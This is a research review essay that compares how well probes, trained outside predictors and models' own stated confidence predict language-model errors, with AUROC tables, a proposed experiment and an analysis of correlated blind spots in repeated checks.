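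The difference between subjects makes sense if success on a factual question depends on what a particular model happened to memorise. Two models can be equally good at trivia while only one of them has learned a minor painter's birthplace. The difficulty of a word problem depends mostly on the problem itself, so any competent reader can judge it. Ashuach and colleagues also gave the target models only the names and nouns from each question and trained new probes on the resulting activations. These probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on factual questions, but none of it on GSM1K. Much of a probe's success on factual questions thus comes from how the model responds to the people and things mentioned, which depends partly on what its training data contained about them.

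### Whether stated confidence is about the model that states it

Probes don't rely on a model's statements about itself. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested such statements, specifically those about the models' abilities, in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They use *individuated metacognition* to mean a model's ability to estimate its chance of answering a particular question correctly without attempting it, beyond any such ability it shares with other models.

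They put questions from six benchmarks to 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model for a yes-or-no answer on whether it could answer without extra help. The help was a Wikipedia passage for SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions; the list of answer options for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and a worked solution for the mathematics problems.

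On factual questions, the models' answers mostly followed a single ordering of questions from easy to hard. The models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they switched from yes to no. Moran and Whiting estimated that on SQuAD this ordering accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' underlying confidence. On mathematics and programming, the judgements had a more complicated structure, but Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory because the assumptions of the statistical method failed there.

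Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, found a similar overlap in other signals. The length of a model's solution and how much its answers varied in meaning over repeated attempts both correlated with how hard a problem was for models in general, even among problems the model itself had solved.

A model may need only a sense of difficulty it shares with other models to be well calibrated. To test whether a model's confidence reflects anything more, Moran and Whiting measured *pairwise calibration*, which compares two models question by question and checks whether the more confident one also does better.

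Suppose half the questions in a quiz are about rivers and half are about painters. Model A answers only the river questions correctly, and model B only the painter questions. If each model is confident only on the questions it gets right, the more confident model is always the correct one, and the pairwise calibration is 1. If the differences in their confidence are unrelated to the topic, it is about 0. If both models are confident on exactly the questions that mention a famous name, their confidence never differs, so it cannot help anyone choose between them, even if those questions are easier.

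A difference in general ability between two models can produce a high score even if neither has information about its own correctness that outsiders lack. Suppose model A can answer easy and medium questions, model B can answer only easy ones, and each predicts success on the questions it can answer. They differ on the medium questions, where A is more confident and more accurate. These predictions require only the difficulty of the question and a rough estimate of the model's overall ability, and an outsider with a short record of past results could have both.

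The average pairwise calibration was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, and 0.072 on MATH. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, it fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH. They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence judgement paired with its result. This preserved each model's own calibration but removed any correlation between models due to question difficulty. Pairwise calibration rose after the shuffle on every benchmark except MATH. In the unshuffled data, then, most of the information in a model's confidence about its own success was also in the other models' confidence, so it cancelled out when the models were compared.

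The apparent exception on MATH does not reflect privileged knowledge, because an outsider of equal skill could have done what the models did. The text they wrote before answering yes or no showed that models trained to reason often solved the problem first and based their confidence on the attempt. The effect came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training, where the median pairwise calibration was 0.129. Pairs in which both models or neither had reasoning training showed no significant effect.

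### The crowd's estimate and the model's own

Moran and Whiting also compared predictors of a single model's success. For each benchmark, they chose models with typical accuracy and confidence, asked each one the yes-or-no question 20 times, and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. The crowd's estimate was the share of all models that said yes when asked once. The text classifier was a logistic regression on features of the question and of the model's written reasoning about its confidence, such as length and the number of words like "maybe". The table gives the AUROCs.

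| Benchmark | Target model | Own confidence | Average of all models | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
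| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The crowd predicted the target model's success better than the target model did in six of the seven cases, and the two were nearly equal in the seventh. On SQuAD, for example, asking all the models was a much better way to predict whether Claude 3 Haiku would get a question right than asking Claude 3 Haiku 20 times.

This does not prove that the model's own confidence contains no private information. Averaging over many models cancels out their individual mistakes about difficulty, whereas asking one model 20 times repeats its mistakes. A model could have some private information and still predict less accurately than the crowd because it is worse at judging difficulty. A stronger test would be to add the model's own confidence to the crowd's estimate and check whether the prediction improves, but Moran and Whiting do not report one. Most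 of the target models in the table are also older or smaller than the best models in the study.

The text classifier beat the model's own confidence in four of the seven cases. The comparison favours the classifier because it, unlike the model, had learned from graded results. Still, the result shows that the models' written reasoning contained clues that were missing from their final yes or no. For instance, longer reasoning about whether they could answer tended to go with wrong answers.

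A yes-or-no answer also leaves out degrees of confidence, and some studies that used finer scales found a little more evidence of self-knowledge. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models rated their confidence on questions about famous and obscure subjects. They mostly gave high ratings for famous subjects and lower ratings for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, models were slightly more confident about facts they knew, with a correlation of 0.134, which explains about 2% of the variation. The subject's fame predicted confidence better than the model's knowledge did for GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, and equally well for Claude.

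*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a much more favourable result. It measures a question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it, and compares attempts only on questions with the same difficulty score. Stated confidence still separated right attempts from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks and four models. However, three other models can sort questions into only four levels of difficulty, so difficulty probably still varied within each level. The confidence scores also ranked attempts, which can contain signs of trouble that an outsider could see too. The result therefore shows that stated confidence can reflect more than general difficulty, but not that the extra information is unavailable to outsiders.

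### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

The best evidence for privileged knowledge comes from a different task, in which models predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of answers they had not yet written, such as the second character or whether the answer would be an even number. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of questions not used in training. They also trained other models on the same examples, so that these outsiders had the same evidence about the target model.

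Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. Extra training data did not help GPT-4o much, and its accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

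Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

They suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then uses that answer to determine the property in question. This helps less with correctness, because correctness also depends on the world. The model that gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 could in principle predict that its answer would end in a 2, but it could not learn from this that the right year was 1882. It might still detect how strongly it favoured 1892 over other years. This would be private information and some evidence about correctness, although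 a model can strongly favour a wrong answer.

The advantage also disappeared on harder tasks. Models could not predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o 76.5% accurate at predicting whether Llama would change an answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?"

Later tests have produced conflicting results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and neither predicted the effects on its own answers better than the other model did after the same training.

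Other critics question whether the apparent cases of introspection involve private information. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) discusses models that infer their own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. This looks like introspection because the setting does not appear in the prompt. But any reader can see when text is highly random, and according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Song and colleagues showed that another model can infer the temperature just as well from the same prompt and text.

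Song and colleagues found a similar pattern for grammar in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, a model's replies tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. The replies therefore showed no special access to the model's own probabilities.

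Part of the debate is about what counts as introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models in the experiments by Binder and colleagues had privileged access to what they had learned, but not that they were aware of their own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) likewise separates privileged access from *second-order computation*, a process that monitors another process in the model. A model that simulates its own answer has privileged access but may not have second-order computation. For predicting errors, only privileged access matters, because an accurate private signal would be just as useful if the model were unaware of it.

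Binder and colleagues regard predicting one's own correctness as a variant of their task. They mention one earlier swap test of it, which Kadavath and colleagues ran on models of roughly GPT-3's ability, and describe the results as mixed but generally positive. This is another reason not to treat the lack of a clear advantage in Xiao and colleagues' tests as final.

### How the results fit together

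Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage in activations on factual questions, while Moran and Whiting found no such advantage in yes-or-no statements. Both results can be right because a model's activations can contain private information about its correctness that never reaches its stated confidence.

Experiments inside a single model support this. Kumaran and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 27B checks its trivia answers and found that its activations just after an answer predicted which errors it could correct on a second try, while its token probabilities, stated confidence and own verdict on the answer did not. The direction in the activations that predicted whether Gemma would reject an answer was also almost unrelated to the direction for P(IK), its estimated chance of knowing the answer, so the error signal was not just a measure of question difficulty. But the experiment did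 not test an outside model given the same question and answer. It therefore shows that the activations contain information missing from the model's visible behaviour, but not that an outsider could never infer that information.

A model's stated confidence also reflects how it tends to answer in general. Moran and Whiting found that models that often said yes on one benchmark tended to do so on others. In Lee's authorship test, DeepSeek V4's stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 5.2 points. Stated confidence that varies so little between questions can't convey much private information, even if the model's activations contain it.

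The results of Xiao and colleagues are also consistent with this. Their fine-tuned predictors could use the models' activations, so the models' failure to put knowledge into words does not explain why self-prediction had so little advantage. But Xiao and colleagues scored the predictors on all the MMLU questions, including the many on which models tend to succeed or fail together. Ashuach and colleagues also found no consistent self-probe advantage on their full test sets. MMLU also mixes factual recall with reasoning, and Ashuach and colleagues' self-probes had no advantage in mathematics.

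The best-supported conclusion is that small open models have a little privileged knowledge of whether they can recall a fact, and a probe can detect some of it, but it adds almost nothing to predictions over an ordinary set of questions. There is no good evidence of such knowledge for mathematics, and at best very weak evidence that it shows in the confidence a model states before attempting a question.

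### A test on frontier models

The largest model in the probe comparison by Ashuach and colleagues had 32 billion parameters. Moran and Whiting tested frontier models but could see only the models' text output. A decisive experiment would combine the two approaches on several frontier models of similar accuracy from different developers, using a large set of unpublished questions hard enough to produce plenty of mistakes. Each model would answer every question many times so that its success rate on each could be measured.

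For each target model, the researchers would first build the best outside predictor they could. It would combine a strong text classifier, probes on the other models' activations and the other models' stated confidence, all trained on the target's graded results. They would then add the target model's own signal and measure

gain = AUROC(outsider + target's signal) − AUROC(outsider + another model's signal).

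The second term is needed because adding any model might improve the prediction a little. The other model would have to be new to the outside predictor and as capable as the target. Measuring the gain over all questions would also avoid handicapping the outsider, as the disagreement subset does. The researchers would repeat the measurement separately for activations, token probabilities and stated confidence, and for facts, mathematics and code. For stated confidence, they would have to stop the model from solving the problem before it replied.

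Researchers could also change what a model knows, as Binder and colleagues changed how GPT-4o behaved. If they fine-tuned a model to forget a few hundred facts, the questions and the activations of all other models would stay the same, so an outsider without new graded results could not tell which facts were gone. If the model's own confidence, or a probe trained before the change, dropped on those facts but not on similar ones, it would be tracking the model's own knowledge rather than general difficulty. The fine-tuning would have to remove the facts without teaching the model to say that it does not know them, because otherwise the model could learn the right confidence from the training examples.

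The main obstacle to this experiment is that it needs activations from several competing companies' models, and developers of closed models rarely let outsiders read them. Researchers could begin with the largest open models. If the gain there were close to zero, on enough questions to detect an improvement of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC, a good outside predictor would predict almost as well without information from inside the model.

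## Which source predicts failure better on familiar and on new questions

An outside predictor can be useful without private knowledge, and having such knowledge doesn't guarantee that a source predicts well. Anyone choosing between an assessor, a probe and the model's own confidence therefore needs to compare how well they rank right answers above wrong ones on the same questions. Published comparisons often favour one source for reasons unrelated to the information it uses.

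### What makes a comparison fair

For a fair comparison, all the sources should make their predictions at the same point. Moran and Whiting trained simple classifiers to predict whether Llama 3.1-70B would solve problems from SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks. A classifier that read only the question had an AUROC of 0.543, below the 0.590 of the model's own confidence. A classifier that also read the model's answer reached 0.858, but this can't be fairly compared with 0.590 because the model stated its confidence before it wrote the program.

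Adding the answer text helped the classifier less on short factual questions. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, it raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.536 to 0.582, still below the model's own 0.622.

The sources should also have the same graded answers to learn from, because these can improve a prediction without adding information about the question. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate their own answers on seven scales, including confidence, effort and ability. A plain average of the seven ratings had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.12 lower than confidence alone. When the researchers used graded answers to learn how to combine the same ratings, the best method had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.17 higher than confidence alone.

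Which source predicts failure better can also depend on the strength of the outside predictor. On trivia questions, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.826. That was higher than the 0.759 of an assessor that used logistic regression on question embeddings, but lower than the 0.853 of one that used XGBoost on the same embeddings.

Finally, a trained outside predictor should be compared with a model trained to assess itself. Damani and colleagues came close to this comparison, and the trained model's own estimates held up better on new tasks than those of a classifier built from the same original model. Such training also changes the model whose answers are being predicted, and could make it more predictable by making it worse. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tests whether a model that learns to judge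 its chances before answering also keeps its ability to solve the problems.

### Three sources on the same questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared an assessor, stated confidence and a pre-generation probe on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and six sets of questions. All three predictions came before the model answered.

The researchers trained the assessor and the probe on TriviaQA, a broad collection of trivia questions. They used 10,000 questions to choose which layer of each model the probe should read. They split the other 48,500 or so into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

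Three of the other sets each covered one narrow factual topic: which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, or which country won a particular Olympic gold medal. The last two sets were simple arithmetic, such as 531 times 955, and GSM8K word problems. Neither the assessor nor the probe was trained on any of these five sets.

The assessor's input was an embedding of each question, made by an OpenAI tool with no access to the target model. For stated confidence, the target model was told to reply with only a percentage for how confident it was of answering correctly. The table gives the AUROCs for three of the six models.

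| Target model | Source | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Assessor | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.528 | 0.558 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stated confidence | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Probe | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Assessor | 0.759 | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.568 | 0.449 | 0.573 |
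| Llama 3.3 70B | Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.694 | 0.665 | 0.913 | 0.598 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Probe | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Assessor | 0.807 | 0.723 | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.400 | 0.584 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Stated confidence | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.758 | 0.531 | 0.517 | 0.513 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |

On familiar trivia, the assessor beat the probe for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, usually by about 0.05. With XGBoost, the assessor beat the probe for all six models. A developer who expects new questions to resemble the graded ones therefore gains no accuracy from reading the activations this way.

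The order reversed on the three new factual sets, where the probe had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 cases across six models. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals, where the assessor led by 0.622 to 0.586. The largest gaps were on cities, where the six probes averaged 0.84, the assessors 0.68 and stated confidence 0.63.

The assessor did worst on arithmetic. Its AUROC was below 0.5 for five of the six models, so the patterns it had learned from trivia tended to predict the opposite of what happened. The probe did best for five models, but for Llama 3.3 70B, the model's stated confidence did better, at 0.913 against 0.835. The researchers had chosen to probe layer 76 of that model because it worked best on trivia. Layer 32 would have given 0.979 on arithmetic, but a developer would need graded arithmetic answers to find that out, and stated confidence needed none.

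On GSM8K, every method was near chance for every model, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.601. Choosing the probe's best layer for this dataset raised its AUROC only to between 0.55 and 0.68. The researchers conclude that the signal for factual recall does not extend to mathematical reasoning.

Their prompt limits that conclusion. It showed three solved word problems with only the final number, which encouraged the models to answer without working through the steps. The models solved between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems. The result therefore applies to models that guess the answer to a word problem immediately, and people rarely use models that way. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes for mathematics that did better on GSM8K, even with a reasoning model, although they too found that longer reasoning can make failures harder to predict.

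Good ranking on a new subject did not guarantee a usable threshold. On city questions, the probe for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.840, but its predictions were 50.0% accurate when the researchers used trivia to set the threshold between predicted success and predicted failure. Accuracy was 77.4% when they both trained the probe and set the threshold on city questions. The scores for city questions probably all fell on one side of the trivia threshold but stayed in roughly the right order. A team that uses a probe on a new subject may therefore need some graded answers from that subject to set the threshold.

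### A private signal or a weak assessor?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues attribute the probe's lead on new subjects to a signal in the activations. They suggest that the assessor relied on features of the trivia questions that happened to correlate with success there but not elsewhere. The XGBoost results fit this explanation. XGBoost fitted the trivia more closely than logistic regression and predicted better there for every model, but it did worse on all 18 combinations of model and new factual set, which covered subjects such as cities and medals.

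The assessor failed, but another outside predictor might have matched the probe. The city questions differ only in the city's name, so success depends largely on whether the model has learned about that city. A general-purpose embedding represents what a text is about, but it may not clearly represent how famous a small English town is. An assessor that also received each city's population, or a count of the web pages that mention it, might have closed much of the gap.

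The probe's scores support this explanation. For five of the six models, the probe did better on questions about cities than on the trivia it was trained on. This makes sense if the probe measures how readily the model recognises a name and the city questions depend on little else, but it would be odd if new questions were always harder to predict.

Besides having different inputs, the probe and the assessors used different methods. The probe used the difference between two averages, while the assessors used logistic regression or decision trees. The simpler method is less able to fit peculiarities of the trivia, which may help it on new subjects regardless of its input. Applying it to the OpenAI embeddings would show how much of the probe's lead comes from the activations. Even that part may not be specific to the target model, since Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' activations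 worked about as well on ordinary test sets. Most of the probe's lead over text embeddings may come from a richer representation of the question that any capable model would have.

Other assessors also transfer better than this one. For instance, the demand ratings in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* kept most of their predictive power on new tasks. Nobody has yet tested them against a probe on the same questions, so this study shows only that a probe beats one kind of assessor.

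A probe's success on new subjects also depends on its training questions. Some probes trained on the narrow sets transferred well and others did not. Probes trained on different narrow sets learned mostly unrelated directions, which suggests that the directions reflected clues particular to each set. Probes trained on trivia transferred best overall, probably because no single clue works across so many topics. Llama 3.3 70B's probes worked on the largest number of other sets, though it was the only model of its size.

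### A trained outsider that reads the answer

An outside predictor can use the model's answer once it exists. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 32,419 graded responses from seven models, including recent closed models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, 11 of which involved images. The researchers favoured benchmarks on which strong models score between 20% and 80%, because a predictor needs plenty of mistakes to learn from.

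The predictor works much like the one Xiao and colleagues trained. It reads the question, the response and, when available, the names of the benchmark and the target model. For comparison, the researchers showed each target model its own answer and asked how confident it was. The table gives the results on 1,953 responses to questions the predictor had not seen.

| Source | AUROC | Calibration error |
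|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated with graded answers | 0.610 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence and response length, combined | 0.649 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5-mini as an untrained judge | 0.532 | 0.110 |
| Trained predictor | 0.863 | 0.107 |

A highlighted summary in the paper gives the main comparison as 0.88 against 0.65, but the results table gives 0.863 and 0.649. The difference is large either way. Stated confidence can still be better calibrated than the trained predictor. After simple recalibration, its average error was about a third of the trained predictor's, although it was no better at picking out the wrong answers.

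The comparison is fair in timing, since both predictions come after the answer, but the two sources did not have the same training. GPT-5-mini, an untrained outside judge that also read the answers, did worse than the target models' own confidence. Being outside the target model was therefore no advantage in itself, and the trained predictor's lead must come largely from its graded examples. The comparison does not include target models trained on the same number of graded answers to judge themselves, which outsiders usually cannot arrange for closed models.

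The predictor could also have scored well by learning which questions are hard. To control for this, Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions that at least one model got right and at least one got wrong, then compared only responses to the same question.

If four models answer a question correctly and two get it wrong, a predictor that reads only the question must give all six responses the same score, so its AUROC within that question is 0.5. The trained predictor averaged 0.726 within questions, so it was detecting something about the individual responses as well as the difficulty of the questions.

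The predictor could still have relied on the models' names, giving higher scores to the stronger models. To test this, the researchers swapped the responses to each question between models but left the names in place. The predictor's scores still followed the correctness of the new responses, with an AUROC of 0.705.

Question difficulty still accounts for much of the overall AUROC of 0.863. In the full test set, the models were right on 17% to 88% of questions, depending on the benchmark, so a predictor could improve its score considerably by recognising the benchmark. Within single benchmarks, the AUROC averaged 0.793, ranging from 0.557 on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, to 0.958 on LiveBench, which covers mathematics, coding and reasoning. Removing the names of the benchmark and the model lowered the overall AUROC to 0.813.

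In the same way, a mixture of easy and hard questions can make self-assessment look better than it is. Moran and Whiting placed every SQuAD question on two scales, one for how confident the models were and one for how well they did. The scales correlated at 0.591. The correlation fell to 0.230 when they dropped the questions on which nearly all models were confident, nearly all were unconfident, nearly all succeeded, or nearly all failed.

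### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Stated confidence may also be a poor test of self-assessment because it is a single number, whereas people's judgements of their own work have several parts. A student might feel able to solve a problem, notice that it took great effort, and be unsure of the result. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether separate questions about judgements like these predict a language model's errors better than its stated confidence does.

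The 38 tasks ranged from translating proverbs to writing code and were divided into an easier and a harder group. Each of the 12 models answered a question and then rated seven things from 1 to 10. Three ratings covered competence (the effort it had put in, its understanding and its ability), and three covered feelings or motives (pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals). The model always rated its confidence last, so that this rating could not influence the others. The researchers treated the ratings only as possible predictors and did not claim that the models feel anything.

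Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence, with high effort indicating likely failure. On the easier tasks, using each model's most predictive rating instead of confidence raised the AUROC by an average of 0.101 for closed models and 0.084 for open ones. On the harder tasks, the average gains were 0.067 and 0.089.

These averages overstate what a user could expect, because the researchers picked the best of the seven ratings after seeing the results. Confidence was one of the seven, so the best rating could never do worse than confidence. But the best rating was nearly always one of competence, most often effort, and effort also added more than any other rating when combined with confidence. Someone who had chosen effort in advance would usually have done better than someone using confidence alone. The ratings of feelings and motives were of little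 use.

Better confidence prompts removed some of the advantage that ability and effort had over confidence. On a smaller group of tasks, asking GPT-5.2 mini for its four best guesses and its confidence in each gave an AUROC of 0.89, the same as its simple ability rating. For the two open models in this test, effort still predicted failure clearly better than every confidence prompt did.

The best rating to ask the model for also depended on the task. Effort predicted failure best on problems that need several steps of reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better for recalling facts. This is plausible because a model can produce a wrong birth year with as little effort as the right one, while high effort on a proof is more likely to indicate trouble. Failure was also easier to predict on recall overall, even with the best rating for each type of task.

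Effort ratings still helped to predict errors after the researchers accounted for the length of the question and response, and mostly also after they accounted for difficulty ratings from another source. This suggests that the ratings reflect more than how hard a question looks. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, so the ratings depend partly on the model. But the study did not include a trained outside predictor, and effort ratings might add nothing to what such a predictor would already capture.

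The models gave all these ratings after answering. In a separate test on the harder tasks, the researchers asked models to reflect before answering and allowed them to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 28.2% of the questions when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 35.2% after reflecting on confidence, 39.4% after reflecting on effort, and 41.5% after reflecting on confidence, effort and ability together. GPT-5.2 mini's accuracy was between 45.6% and 45.8% in all three cases. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse after reflecting on effort than after reflecting on confidence. Asking about competence therefore improves most models' assessments of finished answers, but its value before they answer varies by model.

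### New subjects and new models

Conditions can change in two ways for a source that predicts failure. Users may start asking the same model about a different subject, or the provider may replace the model while the questions stay the same. A source can predict well after one change and badly after the other.

A probe can work on a new subject without any change, as it did with cities, but not on a new model. Each model has its own activations, often with a different number of values in each layer, so a direction that indicates success in Llama has no particular meaning in Qwen. Developers must refit the probe on graded answers from the new model, although 160 may be enough.

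Probes for code have also lost accuracy on new questions. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) used activations from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to judge programs. When the researchers fitted the method on the benchmark BigCodeBench, it was 50.3% to 56.3% accurate on that benchmark. When they fitted it on a different set of programming problems, its accuracy on BigCodeBench was 25.8% to 47.8%, and for one model it did no better than chance. Both benchmarks test programming, so a shared subject does not ensure transfer.

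An assessor needs some record of a new model's results, though results on the 100 reference questions described earlier can be enough. A correctness model may need no record, because it can judge the new model's answer. Xiao and colleagues found that their general predictor worked on unseen models, and Hayes and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. Their predictor averaged an AUROC of 0.814 on 13 models absent from its training, compared with 0.862 on new responses from the models it had trained on. Its AUROC was 0.804 over 380 responses from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the predictor was trained.

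This success depended on which models supplied the training examples. Training on responses from only the four strongest models gave an average of 0.649 on 11 unseen models. Adding GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding two more of the less capable models raised it to 0.814. Weaker models probably make kinds of mistakes that the strongest ones rarely make, though adding them also enlarged the training set.

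The estimates transferred less well as probabilities. On four unseen open models, the calibration error averaged 0.259. Recalibrating with 100 graded answers from each model reduced it to between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on the method.

The same predictor also did well on unseen benchmarks. When five benchmarks at a time were left out of training, its average AUROC was 0.875 on those benchmarks and 0.877 on the included ones. However, the training data still contained similar material. When MathVerse was excluded, for example, two other sets of mathematics problems with diagrams remained. Excluding an entire subject area lowered the AUROC and raised the calibration error to 0.271. About 100 graded answers from the new area reduced that error to 0.050 but could not restore the AUROC.

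Stated confidence requires no retraining or graded answers, so a developer can use it as soon as a new model or subject appears. But its quality is hard to know in advance. With the same prompt on the city questions, it ranged from useless for Llama 3.1 8B (0.500) to fairly good for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.758). A developer therefore still needs some graded answers to check whether stated confidence predicts a model's errors.

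### Which source leads, and where the evidence stops

The table lists the source with the best support in each situation. It compares only sources that researchers tested on the same questions.

| Situation | Leading source | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer, familiar trivia | Assessor, slightly ahead of a probe | Open models only |
| Before the answer, new factual subjects | Probe, in 17 of 18 cases | The assessor used only text embeddings |
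| Before the answer, simple arithmetic after training on trivia | Probe for five models, stated confidence for Llama 3.3 70B | The order for the 70B model depends on the layer |
| Before the answer, word problems after training on trivia | None | The models answered without working |
| After the answer, hard benchmarks, with many graded responses | Correctness model | The self-assessments had no comparable training |
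| After the answer, without graded responses | Self-ratings of effort for reasoning, and of ability or confidence for recall | No trained outsider in the test |

The evidence on the most capable models is incomplete. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could test probes only on open models, and they prompted their one reasoning model the same way as the others. Hayes and colleagues included the newest closed models, but their breakdown of stated confidence by model covers only GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. The gap could be smaller for later models. Meyer and colleagues found that the stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash ranked answers to trivia questions very well, though the questions were easier and the sample contained few errors.

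Even less is known about *agentic tasks*, in which a model takes a series of actions such as searching the web, editing files or running programs. Hayes and colleagues simulated an agent that acts only when its predicted chance of success is high, but they used answers to benchmark questions in place of actions. Their predictor also reads at most 800 characters of a response, and the record of an agent's work can be hundreds of times longer. When they applied it to individual steps of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.53, so it could not identify where a solution went wrong. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) also warns that trained predictors remain brittle when the subject or the length of the text changes.

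An agent's success may depend on something that neither the request nor the model's activations could reveal before it starts, such as a missing file or a failed search. Outside predictors and the model itself would have to update their estimates as the work proceeds, and a fair test would give both the same part of the record at every point.

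## When a model's confidence fails on the same questions as its answers

A confidence score can rank most of a model's answers well and still miss the same kind of mistake every time. For example, training may leave a model with the false belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When a user asks for the capital, the model gives "Sydney" a high probability and states high confidence. It gives the same answer when asked ten times, and when asked in a second prompt whether "Sydney" is correct, it says yes. These four signs that the answer is right all come from the same false belief, so together they are hardly better evidence than one.

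A slip in a calculation will probably not recur on the next attempt, so repeating and reviewing answers can catch it. These checks tend to miss a false belief, because the same belief affects both the new answers and the review.

### Why extra checks stop helping

Suppose a check misses 20% of a model's errors, and each repeat of the check has a fresh 20% chance of missing any given error. Two checks then miss 4% of the errors and three miss 0.8%. Now suppose that 30% of the errors lie in a blind spot that no repeat can see, while the check works as before on the rest. If b is the share of errors in the blind spot and m is the chance of missing any other error, then k checks miss a share of

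b + (1 − b)mᵏ.

| Number of checks | Errors missed, no blind spot | Errors missed, 30% in a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 44% |
| 2 | 4% | 32.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 30.6% |

With the blind spot, the second check catches another 11.2% of the errors and the third only 2.2%. Further checks cannot bring the share of uncaught errors below 30%.

The difference matters to someone who sees only the accepted answers. In this example, the model is right on 80 questions in 100 and the checks never reject a right answer. If the three checks are independent, about 0.2% of the accepted answers are wrong. With the blind spot, about 6 wrong answers pass along with the 80 right ones, so about 7% of the accepted answers are wrong.

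Testing the check once on known errors does not show whether repeated checks will miss the same errors. A developer who finds that one check misses 44% of errors, and assumes that repeats are independent, will expect three checks to miss 0.44³, or 8.5%, when they actually miss 30.6%.

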